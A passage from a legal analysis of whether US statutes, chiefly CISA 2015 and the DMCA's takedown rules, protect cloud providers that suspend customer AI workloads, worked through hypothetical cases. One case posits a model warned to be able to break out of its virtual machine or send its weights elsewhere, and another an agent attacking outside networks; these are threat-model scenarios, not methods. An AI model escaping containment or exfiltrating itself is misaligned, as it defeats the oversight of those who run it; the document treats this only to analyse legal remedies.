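*Blocking traffic* is the safest measure because the weights and data stay intact and the customer's programs keep running. The Senate committee also accepted that a defensive measure on one network may affect others, and meant to exclude it only if the harm was substantial. Blocking only the few addresses that the agent is attacking falls within what the committee accepted. Blocking all traffic to a public chatbot prevents the public from using it while the block lasts, so the customer could claim that the provider had made it "unusable".

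*Pausing with a saved copy* is a closer case. The customer would argue that it could not use its model for nine days and that the Act has no exception for temporary measures. The provider would argue that something is "unusable" only if it no longer works, and that the model worked perfectly once service resumed.

The provider could add that Congress considered a broader exclusion. In explaining its own 2015 bill, the House Intelligence Committee said that companies could not use measures that make somebody else's network "unusable or inaccessible (in whole or in part)", which would easily have covered a locked account. The final wording, in the U.S. Congress' *Cybersecurity Act Of 2015* (2015), omits "inaccessible". This point is fair but not strong, because the Senate's bill never contained the word. Congress may have just followed the Senate's draft, rather than decided that companies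 should be free to lock others out.

The Act protects systems and information, not profits, so the customer's $5 million claim for lost business and a ruined training run does not by itself prove that the provider harmed any information. The amount of information lost in a sudden pause depends on when the customer last saved its training run. If it saved every hour, the pause would destroy at most an hour's work, which costs $2,560 on 1,024 processors at $2.50 an hour each. That would be hard to call substantial harm, although the Act sets no minimum amount for "destroys". If the last copy was a week old, the customer would have a much stronger argument. A provider that can save the state of the machines before pausing them should do so, unless the delay would let an attack continue.

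Deleting the model is the clearest example of what the exclusion describes. It also adds little safety beyond what a pause provides, at least while the provider keeps control of the machines.

### Does the customer's consent solve the problem?

The exclusion does not apply if the owner of the system or information has consented to the measure and had the authority to consent. The owner may not be the customer. A customer that runs another company's model under licence may have no power to consent for the developer, and the developer may never have agreed to the provider's terms.

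If the customer does own the model, it may have given the consent in its contract with the provider. A suspension clause lets the provider suspend service on stated grounds, so the consent covers only those grounds. AWS's clause is broad enough to provide consent in Case 1 and possibly in Case 3. Google's and Microsoft's clauses are narrower, so a customer that had violated nothing could more easily argue that it never consented.

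The customer could also object that a general clause in standard terms is not consent to "such measure", because that phrase suggests that the owner must know roughly what the provider will do. The Act does not say how specific the consent must be. A clause that allows suspension probably covers a pause, but it should not cover deletion, because the customer would not expect that from the word "suspend".

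Consent through standard terms gives a provider little extra protection against a contract claim. A provider with a broad suspension clause already has a good defence, while one with a narrow clause needs more protection but gets only narrow consent. The consent is more useful against claims that do not depend on the contract, such as a claim for damage to property.

A provider that wants to rely on consent should ask for it expressly. In the contract, the customer could agree to traffic blocks and reversible pauses if the provider reasonably suspects an attack or an escape, and confirm that it has obtained the developer's agreement.

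### Whose rights and property may the provider protect?

Even if a suspension qualifies as a defensive measure, § 1503(b) authorises it only for certain systems and purposes. A company may apply a defensive measure to its own information system "in order to protect the rights or property of the private entity", meaning the company itself. It may apply one to another company's system only with that company's written consent and only to protect that company's rights or property.

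The rule on other companies' systems is a poor fit for Case 1. If a court decides that the virtual machines are the customer's system, even a perfectly drafted consent might not be enough, because the provider paused them to protect the companies under apparent attack, not the customer. The rule fits Case 3 better. If a model copies itself onto machines that the customer does not control, the customer may lose an expensive trade secret, so a provider that prevents the copying is protecting the customer's property.

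If the machines are the provider's own system, the question in Case 1 is whether the provider may act to shield outsiders. The argument against is that Congress wrote "the rights or property of the private entity", and those words would have no effect if protecting anyone were enough. The Senate committee said that companies must use these powers to protect their own networks or those of customers who have consented in writing, and the companies under attack in Case 1 are neither the provider nor its consenting customers.

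The provider has three replies. The first is to cite the Senate committee's statement that the law should authorise companies' efforts to protect "themselves and other future victims". This gives the provider less support than it seems to, because the passage is about monitoring networks and sharing information, which is how one company's experience protects the next.

A better reply relies on a separate provision, § 1503(d)(3), which lets a company that has received a *cyber threat indicator* (technical information that describes or identifies a threat) use that information to operate a defensive measure on its own system "for cybersecurity purposes". This provision does not repeat the limit about rights or property, and protecting any information system can be a cybersecurity purpose. The complaints in Case 1 could well count as indicators if they listed the addresses from which the attacks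 came. The two departments give a similar example of a newspaper under attack that shares the addresses sending it malicious traffic. The customer would answer that § 1503(d)(3) concerns the use of information and that § 1503(b) still determines when a company may operate a defensive measure. Both provisions end with a warning against reading them too broadly, which supports the customer's argument.

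The provider's most reliable reply is that it was also protecting itself. An agent that attacks others from the provider's machines uses processors and bandwidth for something the provider has forbidden. Other networks may respond by blocking the provider's addresses, which would disrupt service to its other customers, and the victims may sue it. To qualify for immunity, the provider must act to protect its rights or property, but the Act does not expressly require this to be its only reason. A provider should therefore record those interests when it decides to suspend. If it records only that it acted to protect others from an attack, the customer will use that explanation against it.

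Case 3 may be easier than Case 1 on this point, though harder on the definition of a threat. If the laboratory warned that the model could break out of its virtual machine, the first property at risk would be the provider's own hardware and the software that keeps its customers apart. If the laboratory instead warned that the model could send its weights to a computer elsewhere on the internet, the provider would have to explain what it stood to lose.

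## What CISA 2015 permits and what it shields from lawsuits

CISA 2015 permits a suspension that meets all these conditions, but the customer can still sue because the Act's bar on lawsuits does not cover operating defensive measures.

The Act does not shield a provider from lawsuits over suspending a customer, although *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, lists "implementing protective actions" among the activities that the Act protects from liability. A provider that relied on that line before suspending a customer could face expensive lawsuits without the immunity it expected.

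### The shield leaves out defensive measures

Section 1503 permits private companies to monitor information systems under subsection (a), operate defensive measures under (b), and share or receive threat information under (c). Under § 1505, the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), "no cause of action shall lie or be maintained in any court" against a private company for monitoring under § 1503(a), or for sharing or receiving information under § 1503(c), as long as the company follows the Act's rules. Courts must "promptly" dismiss any such claim. Section 1505 does not refer to § 1503(b), which covers defensive measures.

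The term "defensive measure" in § 1505 may cause confusion because the section protects companies for sharing such a measure but not for using it. If a provider emails another provider a firewall rule that blocks an AI agent's traffic, § 1505 protects both companies for sending and receiving the rule, but protects neither for switching it on.

The Senate Intelligence Committee deliberately left the use of defensive measures out of the liability section. In its 2015 report, the committee said it wanted "to maintain the status quo". It noted that such measures may have a significant impact on networks "or in physical space", and said it was taking no view on whether companies should use them.

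The committee was describing the Senate's bill in April 2015, not the law that Congress passed that December. Both shield only monitoring and the exchange of information, so neither shields the use of defensive measures. The Senate's bill made an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, so a court did not have to dismiss a case against a company that had committed either. The enacted § 1505 has no such exception. It instead provides that the Act creates no duty to share information, and no duty to warn or act after receiving it.

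Leaving out the clause strengthens the enacted shield for the activities it covers. A provider that was grossly negligent in monitoring its machines could still have the lawsuit dismissed if it had met the Act's conditions. The omission doesn't help a provider that suspends a customer, because the shield never covered suspensions.

### Does "notwithstanding any other provision of law" defeat a claim?

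A provider could try to use the permission itself as a defence. Under § 1503(b), a company may operate a defensive measure "notwithstanding any other provision of law". A claim for interference with business or damage to property depends on a rule of law, usually state law. If the permission overrides that rule, the provider did nothing wrongful and does not need immunity from the claim.

The provider would then turn to § 1507(k), in the U.S. Code section titled *Construction and preemption*, which supersedes any state law that "restricts or otherwise expressly regulates" an activity the Act authorises. If suspending the agent is an authorised activity, it should not be punishable under state law.

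The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice also give the provider some support. Their 2024 guidance discusses a company that shares threat information with a federal agency by a route that § 1505 does not cover. The departments noted that the "notwithstanding" authorisation still applies to that sharing, even though the liability protection does not. In their view, the Act "plainly overrides" conflicting federal laws on sharing, both criminal and civil, and it also overrides conflicting state laws. They did not say this about operating defensive measures, but § 1503(b) contains the same "notwithstanding" phrase, and courts usually give a phrase one meaning throughout a statute.

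The customer has three answers.

The first is that all three permissions in § 1503 contain the "notwithstanding" phrase, so if the phrase defeated lawsuits by itself, Congress would not have needed § 1505 to protect monitoring and sharing. The provider could reply that § 1505 still helps companies by requiring prompt dismissal, which spares them the cost of litigation. The two departments take a similar view when they describe the shield as a "further incentive" on top of the permission. This reply is reasonable, but it does not explain why the Senate committee thought it was leaving the law on defensive measures unchanged.

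The customer's second answer is that § 1507(k) displaces a state law only if that law singles out an authorised activity in some way, as the words "or *otherwise* expressly regulates" suggest. A state law that forbade cloud firms to block traffic without a court order would clearly restrict an authorised activity, but the general rule against wrongful interference with business does not mention cybersecurity. The provider would stress the word "restricts" and argue that a rule that makes a company pay $5.55 million for an action restricts that action in practice. Either reading is possible.

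The third answer is the hardest for the provider to rebut. Under § 1507(g), nothing in the Act, including the permission in § 1503(b), may be read to "amend, repeal, or supersede" any contract or terms of service between private companies. The provider might argue that § 1507(g) is one of the "other" provisions that the permission overrides, but then § 1507(g) would have almost no effect. A contract is also a promise the provider chose to make, which people don't normally call a "provision of law".

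The permission therefore probably overrides some rules that would make a suspension unlawful whatever the parties had agreed, such as a statute against interfering with computers, but it does not release the provider from its own promises.

### Which of the customer's claims the permission could meet

The customer can still sue for *breach of contract*. If the provider's suspension clause does not cover an honest mistake, CISA 2015 does not extend it to cover one, and the customer can claim the $552,960 for nine days of processors it could not use. Whether it can recover the other $5 million depends on the contract's exclusions, which § 1507(g) preserves along with the customer's rights.

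A provider can use this to its advantage by drafting a contract in which the customer agrees that the provider may operate any measure that meets the Act's definition, and that doing so will not breach the contract. Section 1507(g) preserves that clause too, so the provider obtains by agreement part of the protection that Congress withheld. The clause should copy out the definition instead of citing the Act, because the Act has twice expired.

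*Interference with business* is the claim the permission is most likely to defeat. Even if a court rejects the full "notwithstanding" argument, the customer usually has to show that the interference was wrongful or improper, and a federal statute that expressly allows the conduct is good evidence that it was not.

A claim for *damage to property* depends largely on whether the suspension was a defensive measure. The stronger the customer's proof that the suspension ruined its model, the more easily it can argue that the suspension fell outside the definition. If the suspension qualifies, the provider can argue that the permission overrides the state rule on property damage. Section 1507(g) also preserves trade secret rights, so the provider cannot use the permission to justify taking the customer's trade secrets.

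An unfair competition claim depends on the provider's motive, because the permission requires a cybersecurity purpose. Section 1507(e) also bars reading the Act to permit monopolisation. An honest provider could rely on the permission only after defeating the allegation that its stated purpose was a pretext, which may take years.

The permission may be more useful as a defense to a claim by the hospital that relied on the customer's model. The hospital has no contract with the provider for § 1507(g) to preserve, so it would have to sue under the kind of general state rule that the "notwithstanding" phrase might override.

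### Case 1, step by step

In Case 1 (the attacking agent), the provider would probably inspect the customer's workload, suspend it, warn other providers and tell the government. The suspension causes the whole $5.55 million loss, but the Act protects it less than any of the other steps.

CISA 2015 shields a provider from lawsuits for inspecting a customer's workload. For a cybersecurity purpose, the provider may monitor its own information system, and any information stored on it or passing through it, without the customer's consent. According to the Senate committee's report, "monitor" includes acquiring, scanning or possessing information, so the term can cover copying a suspicious program as well as watching its traffic. This protection fills a gap in Section 230, which does not excuse an unlawful search.

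If a court treats the customer's virtual machines as the customer's own system, the shield covers monitoring them only if the provider has the customer's authorisation and written consent. Monitoring traffic as it crosses the provider's own network is safer. The provider must also protect any threat information it collects against unauthorised access.

A customer whose contract forbids the provider from inspecting the customer's content might argue that § 1507(g) keeps that promise enforceable. The provider would answer that § 1505 bars every "cause of action" over authorised monitoring and makes no exception for contracts. The text does not settle which provision prevails. Even if § 1507(g) did, the customer would struggle to show that the inspection, rather than the suspension, caused it much financial loss.

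CISA 2015 authorises a provider to suspend a workload if the pause qualifies as a defensive measure and the provider is protecting its own rights or property, but it does not shield the provider from lawsuits over the suspension. If either condition fails, the Act does not authorise the suspension, and the provider must rely on its contract or another law.

*The act shields a provider that warns other providers if the warning keeps to technical information.* A company may share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with any other company for a cybersecurity purpose. It must first remove personal information about specific individuals that it knows is not directly related to a threat, and it must respect any lawful restrictions set by whoever supplied the information. For example, if the companies under apparent attack sent the provider their server logs on condition that it keep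 them private, it could not simply forward them.

The provider's mistake in Case 1 makes it less clear whether the information it shares counts as an indicator. The agent had permission to attack, so there was no real cybersecurity threat, and the definition of an indicator does not include the word "suspected". But several kinds of indicator do not depend on a real threat. One is "a method of defeating a security control", and the agent used such methods even though it had permission. A bare list of the agent's addresses is harder to classify. The provider could instead send the addresses as a blocking rule, because a defensive measure may address a threat that is only suspected.

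If the warning qualifies, § 1505 should also bar a defamation claim, which Section 230 would not do for the provider's own statements. The protection would not cover an extra paragraph calling the customer a criminal enterprise, since an indicator contains only what is *necessary* to describe or identify a threat or vulnerability. A second provider that cuts off the customer after reading the warning is operating its own defensive measure, which CISA 2015 permits but does not shield from lawsuits.

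CISA 2015 authorises providers to share information with the government by several routes, but only some of those routes shield them from lawsuits. To be shielded, a provider must share the information in a way consistent with § 1504(c)(1)(B). The ordinary route is a system run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which accepts automated reports, a web form and email. The two departments identify two exceptions. A company may write to its own federal regulator about a threat, and it may discuss with any federal agency an indicator it has already shared through DHS or with its regulator.

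A provider that emails the FBI first is therefore authorised to do so but, in the departments' view, is not protected from lawsuits under § 1505. The Senate committee had expected a telephone call, letter or meeting to be protected whether or not the company used the DHS system first. The departments do not list these as a separate route, so a cautious provider would report to DHS before contacting the FBI. This may matter little in practice, because the departments also say reporting a crime to law enforcement generally raises no liability issues.

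The departments give an example that closely resembles Case 1. In it, a cloud provider sees an attacker using virtual servers that the provider has leased out. The provider may tell the government about the attacker's methods and the organisations affected, so that somebody can warn the victims. The departments do not discuss whether the provider may shut the servers down.

Together, these rules discourage the provider from stopping the agent. The Act gives it strong protection against lawsuits for monitoring and reporting the agent, and creates no duty to do more. If the provider also stops the agent, it risks lawsuits that the Act does not protect it from. Victims might sue a provider that left the agent running, but they would have to base their claim on another law.

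### When several providers cut off one customer

An agent that loses its machines at one provider might continue running on another provider's machines. If the first provider in Case 1 warns two competitors that also rent machines to the customer, and all three suspend the customer that evening, the customer may claim that they conspired against it.

Section 1503(e) exempts certain cooperation between private companies from antitrust law, the US law against agreements that restrict competition. Two or more private companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging indicators or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose, or by giving each other "assistance" to prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat. The two departments say the exemption also applies to state antitrust laws that resemble the federal ones. They cite a 2014 federal policy statement, which concluded that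 properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

The warning should therefore be safe, but the three suspensions are harder to defend. The exemption is subject to § 1507(e), under which nothing in the Act may be read to permit "boycotting". The providers would argue that they acted together to help mitigate a threat, but the customer would call this a group refusal to deal, which is a boycott in the ordinary sense. The Senate committee wanted courts to read the two provisions together, and wrote that it did not intend to protect anti-competitive behaviour "under the guise of cybersecurity".

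Section 1507(e) removes the antitrust exemption for a joint suspension but doesn't make the suspension illegal. A court would then apply ordinary antitrust law and ask, among other things, whether the providers had agreed to act together. Three firms that receive the same warning may well reach the same decision separately. Their position is much weaker if they hold a call and agree that none of them will take the customer back until all three are satisfied.

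Each provider should therefore check the warning against its own logs, decide for itself whether to suspend the customer, and record its reasons. It should also decide for itself when to restore service. The first provider can share the agent's addresses and techniques, but it should neither ask the others to suspend the customer nor promise to keep its own suspension in place until they do. A permanent shared list of banned customers would be even riskier, since CISA 2015 also does not permit exchanges of "customer lists" (§ 1507(e)).

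These limits make it hard to contain an agent that can move quickly between clouds. The Act protects sharing the information that makes a simultaneous shutdown possible, but it gives little assurance to providers that agree in advance to carry out such a shutdown.

### The lapses and renewals

Congress wrote CISA 2015 to last ten years, and the Act expired on September 30, 2025. It remained lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown until a temporary law revived it through January 30, 2026, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026*. It then lapsed again for a few days, until President Trump signed a spending law on February 3 that renewed it until September 30, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warns that this pattern makes it hard for companies to know whether they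 can rely on the Act.

The latest extension, part of another temporary funding law, moved CISA 2015's expiry date to December 11, 2026. The Senate passed the law by 90 votes to 6 in August and the House by 370 to 48 in September, according to ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*.

A provider that suspended a customer during one of the lapses needs to know whether the later renewal covers the suspension. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes the February renewal as retroactive to September 30, 2025. Hunton describes it as changing only the expiry date. The two descriptions can be reconciled because section 1510(a) makes the Act effective for a single period that begins on December 18, 2015, so replacing the end date would leave no gap.

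A customer would object that the provider had no permission on the day it acted. The customer might also cite a renewal bill that Senator Gary Peters introduced during the 2025 shutdown. According to Roll Call, the bill would have expressly made the liability protections retroactive, which suggests that its drafters did not want to leave retroactivity to inference.

If the Act lapses in future, § 1510(b) will keep it in force for authorised actions taken before the expiry and for information obtained through them. If a provider collected logs on December 9 and the Act expired two days later, the customer could not use the expiry to revive a claim over the monitoring. The provider could also argue that the Act still protects sharing those logs, although the sharing would be a new action.

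Protection is less certain for a suspension that runs past the expiry date. If the provider paused the machines for nine days starting December 8, five of those days would fall after December 11. The provider would argue that the pause was a single action taken on December 8. The customer would reply that § 1503(b) permits a company to *operate* a measure, and that the provider was still operating this one on December 16. This matters less to a provider with a good suspension clause, because its contract does not expire with the Act.

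Opinions differ on how much damage a longer lapse would do. The Congressional Research Service warns that the exchange of threat information and the market for security services "may collapse" without the Act's authorisations. Michael Daniel, of the threat-sharing group, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal, though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. He has seen only brief lapses, when companies could reasonably expect Congress to restore the law.

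### The House defence bill

The main attempt at a long renewal is Section 1706 of H.R. 8800, the House's annual defence policy bill. Riley reports in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* that the House passed the bill 216 to 212 on July 22, 2026. Section 1706 would extend CISA 2015 through 2035 and add definitions of artificial intelligence and critical infrastructure. According to MeriTalk, it would also update information-sharing procedures and address AI that companies deploy strictly for cybersecurity.

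The Senate has not passed its own version. A vote to begin debate failed in July, and The Record reports that the Senate's draft contained no matching extension. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to limit government pressure over online speech. On November 1, a coalition of 35 business associations asked congressional leaders to keep Section 1706 in the final bill. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) describes a stand-off that had already lasted more than a year. Negotiators dropped the renewal from the previous year's defence bill, according to Akin Gump's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation*.

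In late November, leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a final text, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'* reports that in early December, Congress still had to pass new funding before December 11, and the White House had sent it a list of requests for another temporary funding law. Such a law could briefly extend CISA 2015 again, as earlier ones did. A longer renewal may become easier in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and Paul loses his position as chair.

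Industry groups have also tied the Act's renewal to Gold Eagle, a new Treasury Department clearing house where companies and agencies work together to find and fix software vulnerabilities. They wrote in a July letter, quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), that the programme depends on the Act's protections.

Section 1706 would give providers more certainty about how long the Act will last, but none of the changes that MeriTalk describes would shield them from lawsuits for operating a defensive measure. A definition of AI might make it easier to share information about a dangerous model, but it would not stop the model's owner from suing over a shutdown. To block such suits, Congress would have to extend § 1505 to measures operated under § 1503(b) and decide whether the new protection should override the contracts that § 1507(g) preserves.

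## US laws that protect blocking of particular harms

Congress left suspensions out of the liability shield in CISA 2015, but it has expressly protected other kinds of mistaken blocking. Copyright law protects a service that removes material someone claims is infringing. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 does the same for intimate images published without consent. Congress also ordered telephone rules that protect carriers when they block unwanted or illegal calls. These laws would cover a dangerous AI system only by coincidence, but their wording shows how Congress writes protections for honest mistakes.

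### Copyright: § 512(g)

Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), a service that stores infringing material for its users can avoid liability to the copyright owner if, among other things, it removes the material quickly after a complaint. Because the user may then sue over the removal, Congress included a separate protection in 17 U.S.C. § 512(g)(1). A service provider that in good faith removes material or activity, or disables access to it, is not liable "to any person for any claim" based on that action if someone has claimed that the material or activity infringes copyright or the facts make infringement apparent. The protection applies "regardless of whether the material or activity is ultimately determined to be infringing".

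This wording would settle several arguments that a cloud provider faces under Section 230(c)(2). The definition of "service provider" includes anyone who provides online services or operates the facilities for them, so the operator of a single-tenant cluster should qualify. "Activity" can cover a running program as well as a stored file. "Any person" includes the hospital that has no contract with the provider, and "any claim" should include breach of contract. But the provider must already have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts.

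If the provider removes a customer's stored material because of a copyright notice, it keeps the immunity only if it follows a set procedure:

1. The provider promptly tells the customer about the removal.
2. The customer may send a counter-notice. It must state, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, and it must accept the jurisdiction of a federal court.
3. The provider forwards the counter-notice to whoever complained and warns that it will restore the material in 10 business days.
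4. The provider restores the material 10 to 14 business days after it received the counter-notice, unless the complainant first reports that it has sued the customer for an order to stop the infringement.

The provider never has to decide who is right, but the customer has to wait for its service to be restored. If the customer in the test cases sent a counter-notice on a Monday, it would get its service back two weeks later at the earliest. By then it would have lost $860,160 of processor time, compared with $552,960 for the nine-day suspension. Even a provider that realises its mistake on the second day has a reason to delay restoring service, because section 512(g)(4) protects it from an infringement claim over the restored material only if it follows the procedure, including the 10-day wait.

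The counter-notice procedure applies only when the provider acts on a notice. A provider that discovers apparent infringement itself keeps its immunity without having to let the customer file a counter-notice, so the customer has fewer rights than if an outsider had sent a signed notice.

Under § 512(f), anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing must pay the damages and legal fees of those injured when a provider relies on the false claim. The same rule applies to a customer who lies in a counter-notice. In *Stevens v. Vodka & Milk*, a federal court cited earlier rulings that § 512 displaces state-law claims over false takedown notices. One of those rulings described the section as a careful balance between immunity and relief for misuse.

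It is hard to prove that an accuser knowingly lied. *It Takes a Lot for 512(f) Claims to Survive a Motion* (Goldman, 2026) describes a dispute over counter-notices in which the claimant, Cordova, alleged that an opponent had demanded $9,000 from him and warned that YouTube might penalise his channel once the videos were restored. Few accusers leave that much evidence. If the accuser and the provider both made an honest mistake, neither owes the customer anything under § 512, and the customer bears the whole loss.

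### What happens when a service ignores the counter-notice

Most rulings on mistaken copyright removals concern services that did not follow the procedure. In *Hopson v. Google*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin in 2023, the owner of an image-sharing site complained that Google had delisted some of the site's content after receiving copyright notices. He sent counter-notices, but Google had allegedly still not restored some of the content after more than five years. Judge Conley held that § 512(g) gives a service a defence but does not give the owner a right to sue. If Google ignored the procedure, it would lose that defence against some other claim, "such as a state contract or tort law claim".

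The owner's other claims failed too, because Conley accepted that the First Amendment protects a search engine's choice of results. A cloud firm would find that argument harder to make, since it exercises little editorial judgement when it rents out processors. According to the blog internetcases, a California court held in *Finley v. YouTube* (2022) that the DMCA gives people no right to sue the platform that took down their content.

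Courts have also rejected contract claims against YouTube. In *YouTuber Loses Lawsuit Over Channel Termination*, Goldman (2020) reports that Judge Alsup rejected a user's claim over counter-notices that YouTube had not honoured, because YouTube's terms left restoration to its discretion. In *Hall v. YouTube* (N.D. Cal. 2025), a video creator sued over YouTube's handling of copyright notices and a seven-day suspension of his channel. Judge Orrick dismissed the contract claim because YouTube's terms gave it broad discretion, and the tort claims because Section 230 barred them.

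None of these courts relied on § 512(g)(1) to excuse a mistaken removal. Goldman, in *Services Aren’t Liable for Ignoring the DMCA’s 512(g) Counternotification Procedures*, concludes that services never need the provision because their terms of service and other legal doctrines already protect them. That is convincing for a free video site that has promised its users very little, but less so for a cloud firm that has sold reserved processors and may suspend them only on listed grounds. A provider that was wrong about an infringement might well need § 512(g)(1) under Google Cloud's or Azure's standard terms.

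### Intimate images: the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI forgeries, and requires certain platforms to remove them on request (Congressional Research Service, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2025). The President signed it on May 19, 2025, and platforms had a year to set up a removal process.

Under § 3 of the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a person shown in an image can ask a platform to remove it by sending a signed request that identifies the image and states a good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The platform must then remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can penalise a platform that does not reasonably comply.

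In return, a platform is not liable for "any claim" based on a good-faith removal, even if the image turns out to be lawful. The clause closely follows § 512(g)(1), but one difference could matter. The copyright provision covers material that someone claims is infringing *or* that the facts show to be infringing, while the newer Act covers "material claimed to be a nonconsensual intimate visual depiction based on facts or circumstances" that make unlawful publication apparent.

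Read literally, this requires both a claim and convincing facts, so a platform that removed an image based only on a request might comply with the Act but not be protected by it. A court would probably avoid that result by treating a properly completed request as one of the relevant circumstances.

The Act contains no counter-notice procedure, so someone who posted a lawful image has no right under the Act to get it back if a platform removes it by mistake. Under the Act, a platform risks a penalty for leaving up an image it should have removed, but not for removing a lawful one.

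The protection covers only a "covered platform", which must serve the public and either primarily provide a forum for user-generated content or regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) reads the Act as covering cloud computing and storage platforms. The Act's exclusions do not list them, but a service must still meet the definition to be covered. A file-sharing service with public pages might meet it, but a firm that mainly rents out processors probably does not.

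Even a covered platform would have trouble using the Act to defend suspending an AI image generator. The Act protects removing an image, but it does not clearly protect shutting down the model that produced it, because it lacks the word "activity" found in § 512(g)(1).

### Telephone calls: the FCC's safe harbours

Telephone carriers have legal duties to complete calls, so a carrier that blocks a lawful call by mistake could breach them. In the TRACED Act, a law against illegal automated calls, Congress directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to give carriers safe harbours for erroneous blocking and to make mistakes easier to find and fix (FCC, 2020). The resulting rules are at 47 C.F.R. § 64.1200(k) in the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations.

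A phone carrier may block calls to its customers if it uses "reasonable analytics" to identify unwanted calls and considers caller ID authentication where available. It must let customers opt out, charge them nothing extra, and treat competitors neutrally. The FCC (2021) extended this rule to let a carrier block calls without offering an opt-out if it reasonably determines that they belong to a pattern "highly likely to be illegal". The carrier must have people oversee this blocking and must stop as soon as it has actual knowledge that the calls are probably lawful.

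A separate safe harbour covers cutting off another carrier, which resembles a cloud provider suspending a customer. The FCC must first notify the other carrier that it is carrying illegal calls. If that carrier does not effectively stop those calls within 48 hours, or does not take effective steps to keep its customers from making more, a carrier that receives its traffic may cut it off. The blocking carrier must send the FCC a short explanation beforehand. The FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2020) adds that the blocking carrier may decide whether the other carrier has done enough, provided it does so in good faith and on a rational basis. The FCC accepted that some lawful calls would be blocked but concluded that the benefits outweighed this drawback.

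Forty-eight hours is quick for a regulator, but it is slow compared with the speed of AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. The FCC can also *require* carriers to cut off a persistent offender, but it must first allow at least 14 days to comply with a notice and at least another 14 days to answer a preliminary order, then wait 30 days after the final order.

Carriers must publish a contact point where blocked callers can complain free of charge. If the complaint is credible and the carrier agrees that it made a mistake, it must promptly stop blocking the number. The FCC made these arrangements a condition of both original safe harbours. To ensure that callers know they have been blocked, the FCC (2025) made "603+" the only code for telling callers that analytics blocked their call on an internet-based network. Carriers may never block emergency calls to 911 under these rules.

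The safe harbours protect carriers only against liability under the Communications Act and the FCC's rules. They do not bar state-law claims for breach of contract or interference with business, so a similar rule for cloud firms would still let the customer bring its main claims.

### The three laws compared

| | Copyright, § 512(g) | TAKE IT DOWN Act, § 3 | Call blocking, § 64.1200(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
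| Harm named | Copyright infringement | Intimate images published without consent | Unwanted or illegal calls |
| Trigger | A claim of infringement, or facts that make it apparent | A claim, apparently with facts that support it | Analytics that identify the calls; for another carrier, an FCC notice and a failure to act on it |
| Mental standard | Good faith | Good faith | Reasonable analysis; for another carrier, good faith and a rational basis |
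| Claims barred | Any claim by anyone | Any claim | Claims under the Communications Act and FCC rules only |
| Remedy for a mistake | Counter-notice and restoration in 10 to 14 business days, if the provider acted on a notice; damages from a knowing liar | None in the Act | Free complaint, and prompt unblocking if the carrier accepts that it was wrong |
| Rulings on mistakes | *Hopson* and *Finley*: no right to sue under the DMCA | Uncertain | Uncertain |

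### Could any of them cover the test cases?

In Case 1 (the attacking agent), the suspected harm is computer intrusion, which none of these laws mentions. The staff who complained were not claiming copyright infringement either. If the agent had also appeared to be copying the companies' private code onto the provider's machines, § 512(g)(1) might protect the provider for disabling that activity, but it would not clearly protect the provider for shutting down the agent's other work.

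These laws fit Case 2, the weapons adviser, even less well, because the model's answers are neither intimate images nor telephone calls. A publisher might complain that the model was reproducing its textbook, but the law would protect the provider only for acting on that complaint in good faith. If the provider's internal messages were all about biological weapons, the customer would argue that the copyright complaint was a pretext.

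In Case 3, the precaution, copyright law most plausibly applies if the model weights were stolen. The model's developer might send the provider a notice saying that the customer is running a copy of the weights without permission. It is uncertain whether copyright protects weights, since a training process sets the numbers rather than a person. The provider would not have to resolve that question, because § 512(g)(1) covers material "claimed to be infringing" even if a court later rejects the claim. Section 512(c) also refers to "an activity using the material", which describes running a model fairly well. The provider would therefore have a stronger argument for pausing the machines under copyright law than under Section 230.

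But the protection depends on the accusation of theft, not on the danger. If the customer sent a counter-notice and the developer did not sue, the provider would have to restore the model within 14 business days to keep its immunity, even if the warning about escape still stood. If the customer had trained the model itself, no developer could honestly send a notice. A provider that asked a developer for a copyright notice to justify a safety decision would endanger its own claim of good faith, and the developer would risk liability under § 512(f) if it knew the accusation was false.

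### What Section 230(c)(2) lacks

All three laws name the harm, so a judge applying § 512(g)(1) doesn't have to decide whether infringement resembles obscenity or harassment. On the narrow reading of Section 230, a judge must make that comparison to decide whether material is "otherwise objectionable". A law that named computer intrusion or help with biological weapons would make Cases 1 and 2 much simpler. Case 3 would remain difficult, because "facts or circumstances" can make an infringement apparent but can rarely make apparent something a model has not yet done. The telephone rules are a better pattern for that case because they protect a reasonable judgement that calls are *likely* to be illegal.

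The copyright and telephone rules also give a person who is wrongly blocked a way to get the block reversed, which Section 230(c)(2) does not. A provider can satisfy Section 230's conditions without telling the customer what it did, hearing the customer's side or ever restoring service. A long delay may be evidence of bad faith, but the statute sets no deadline.

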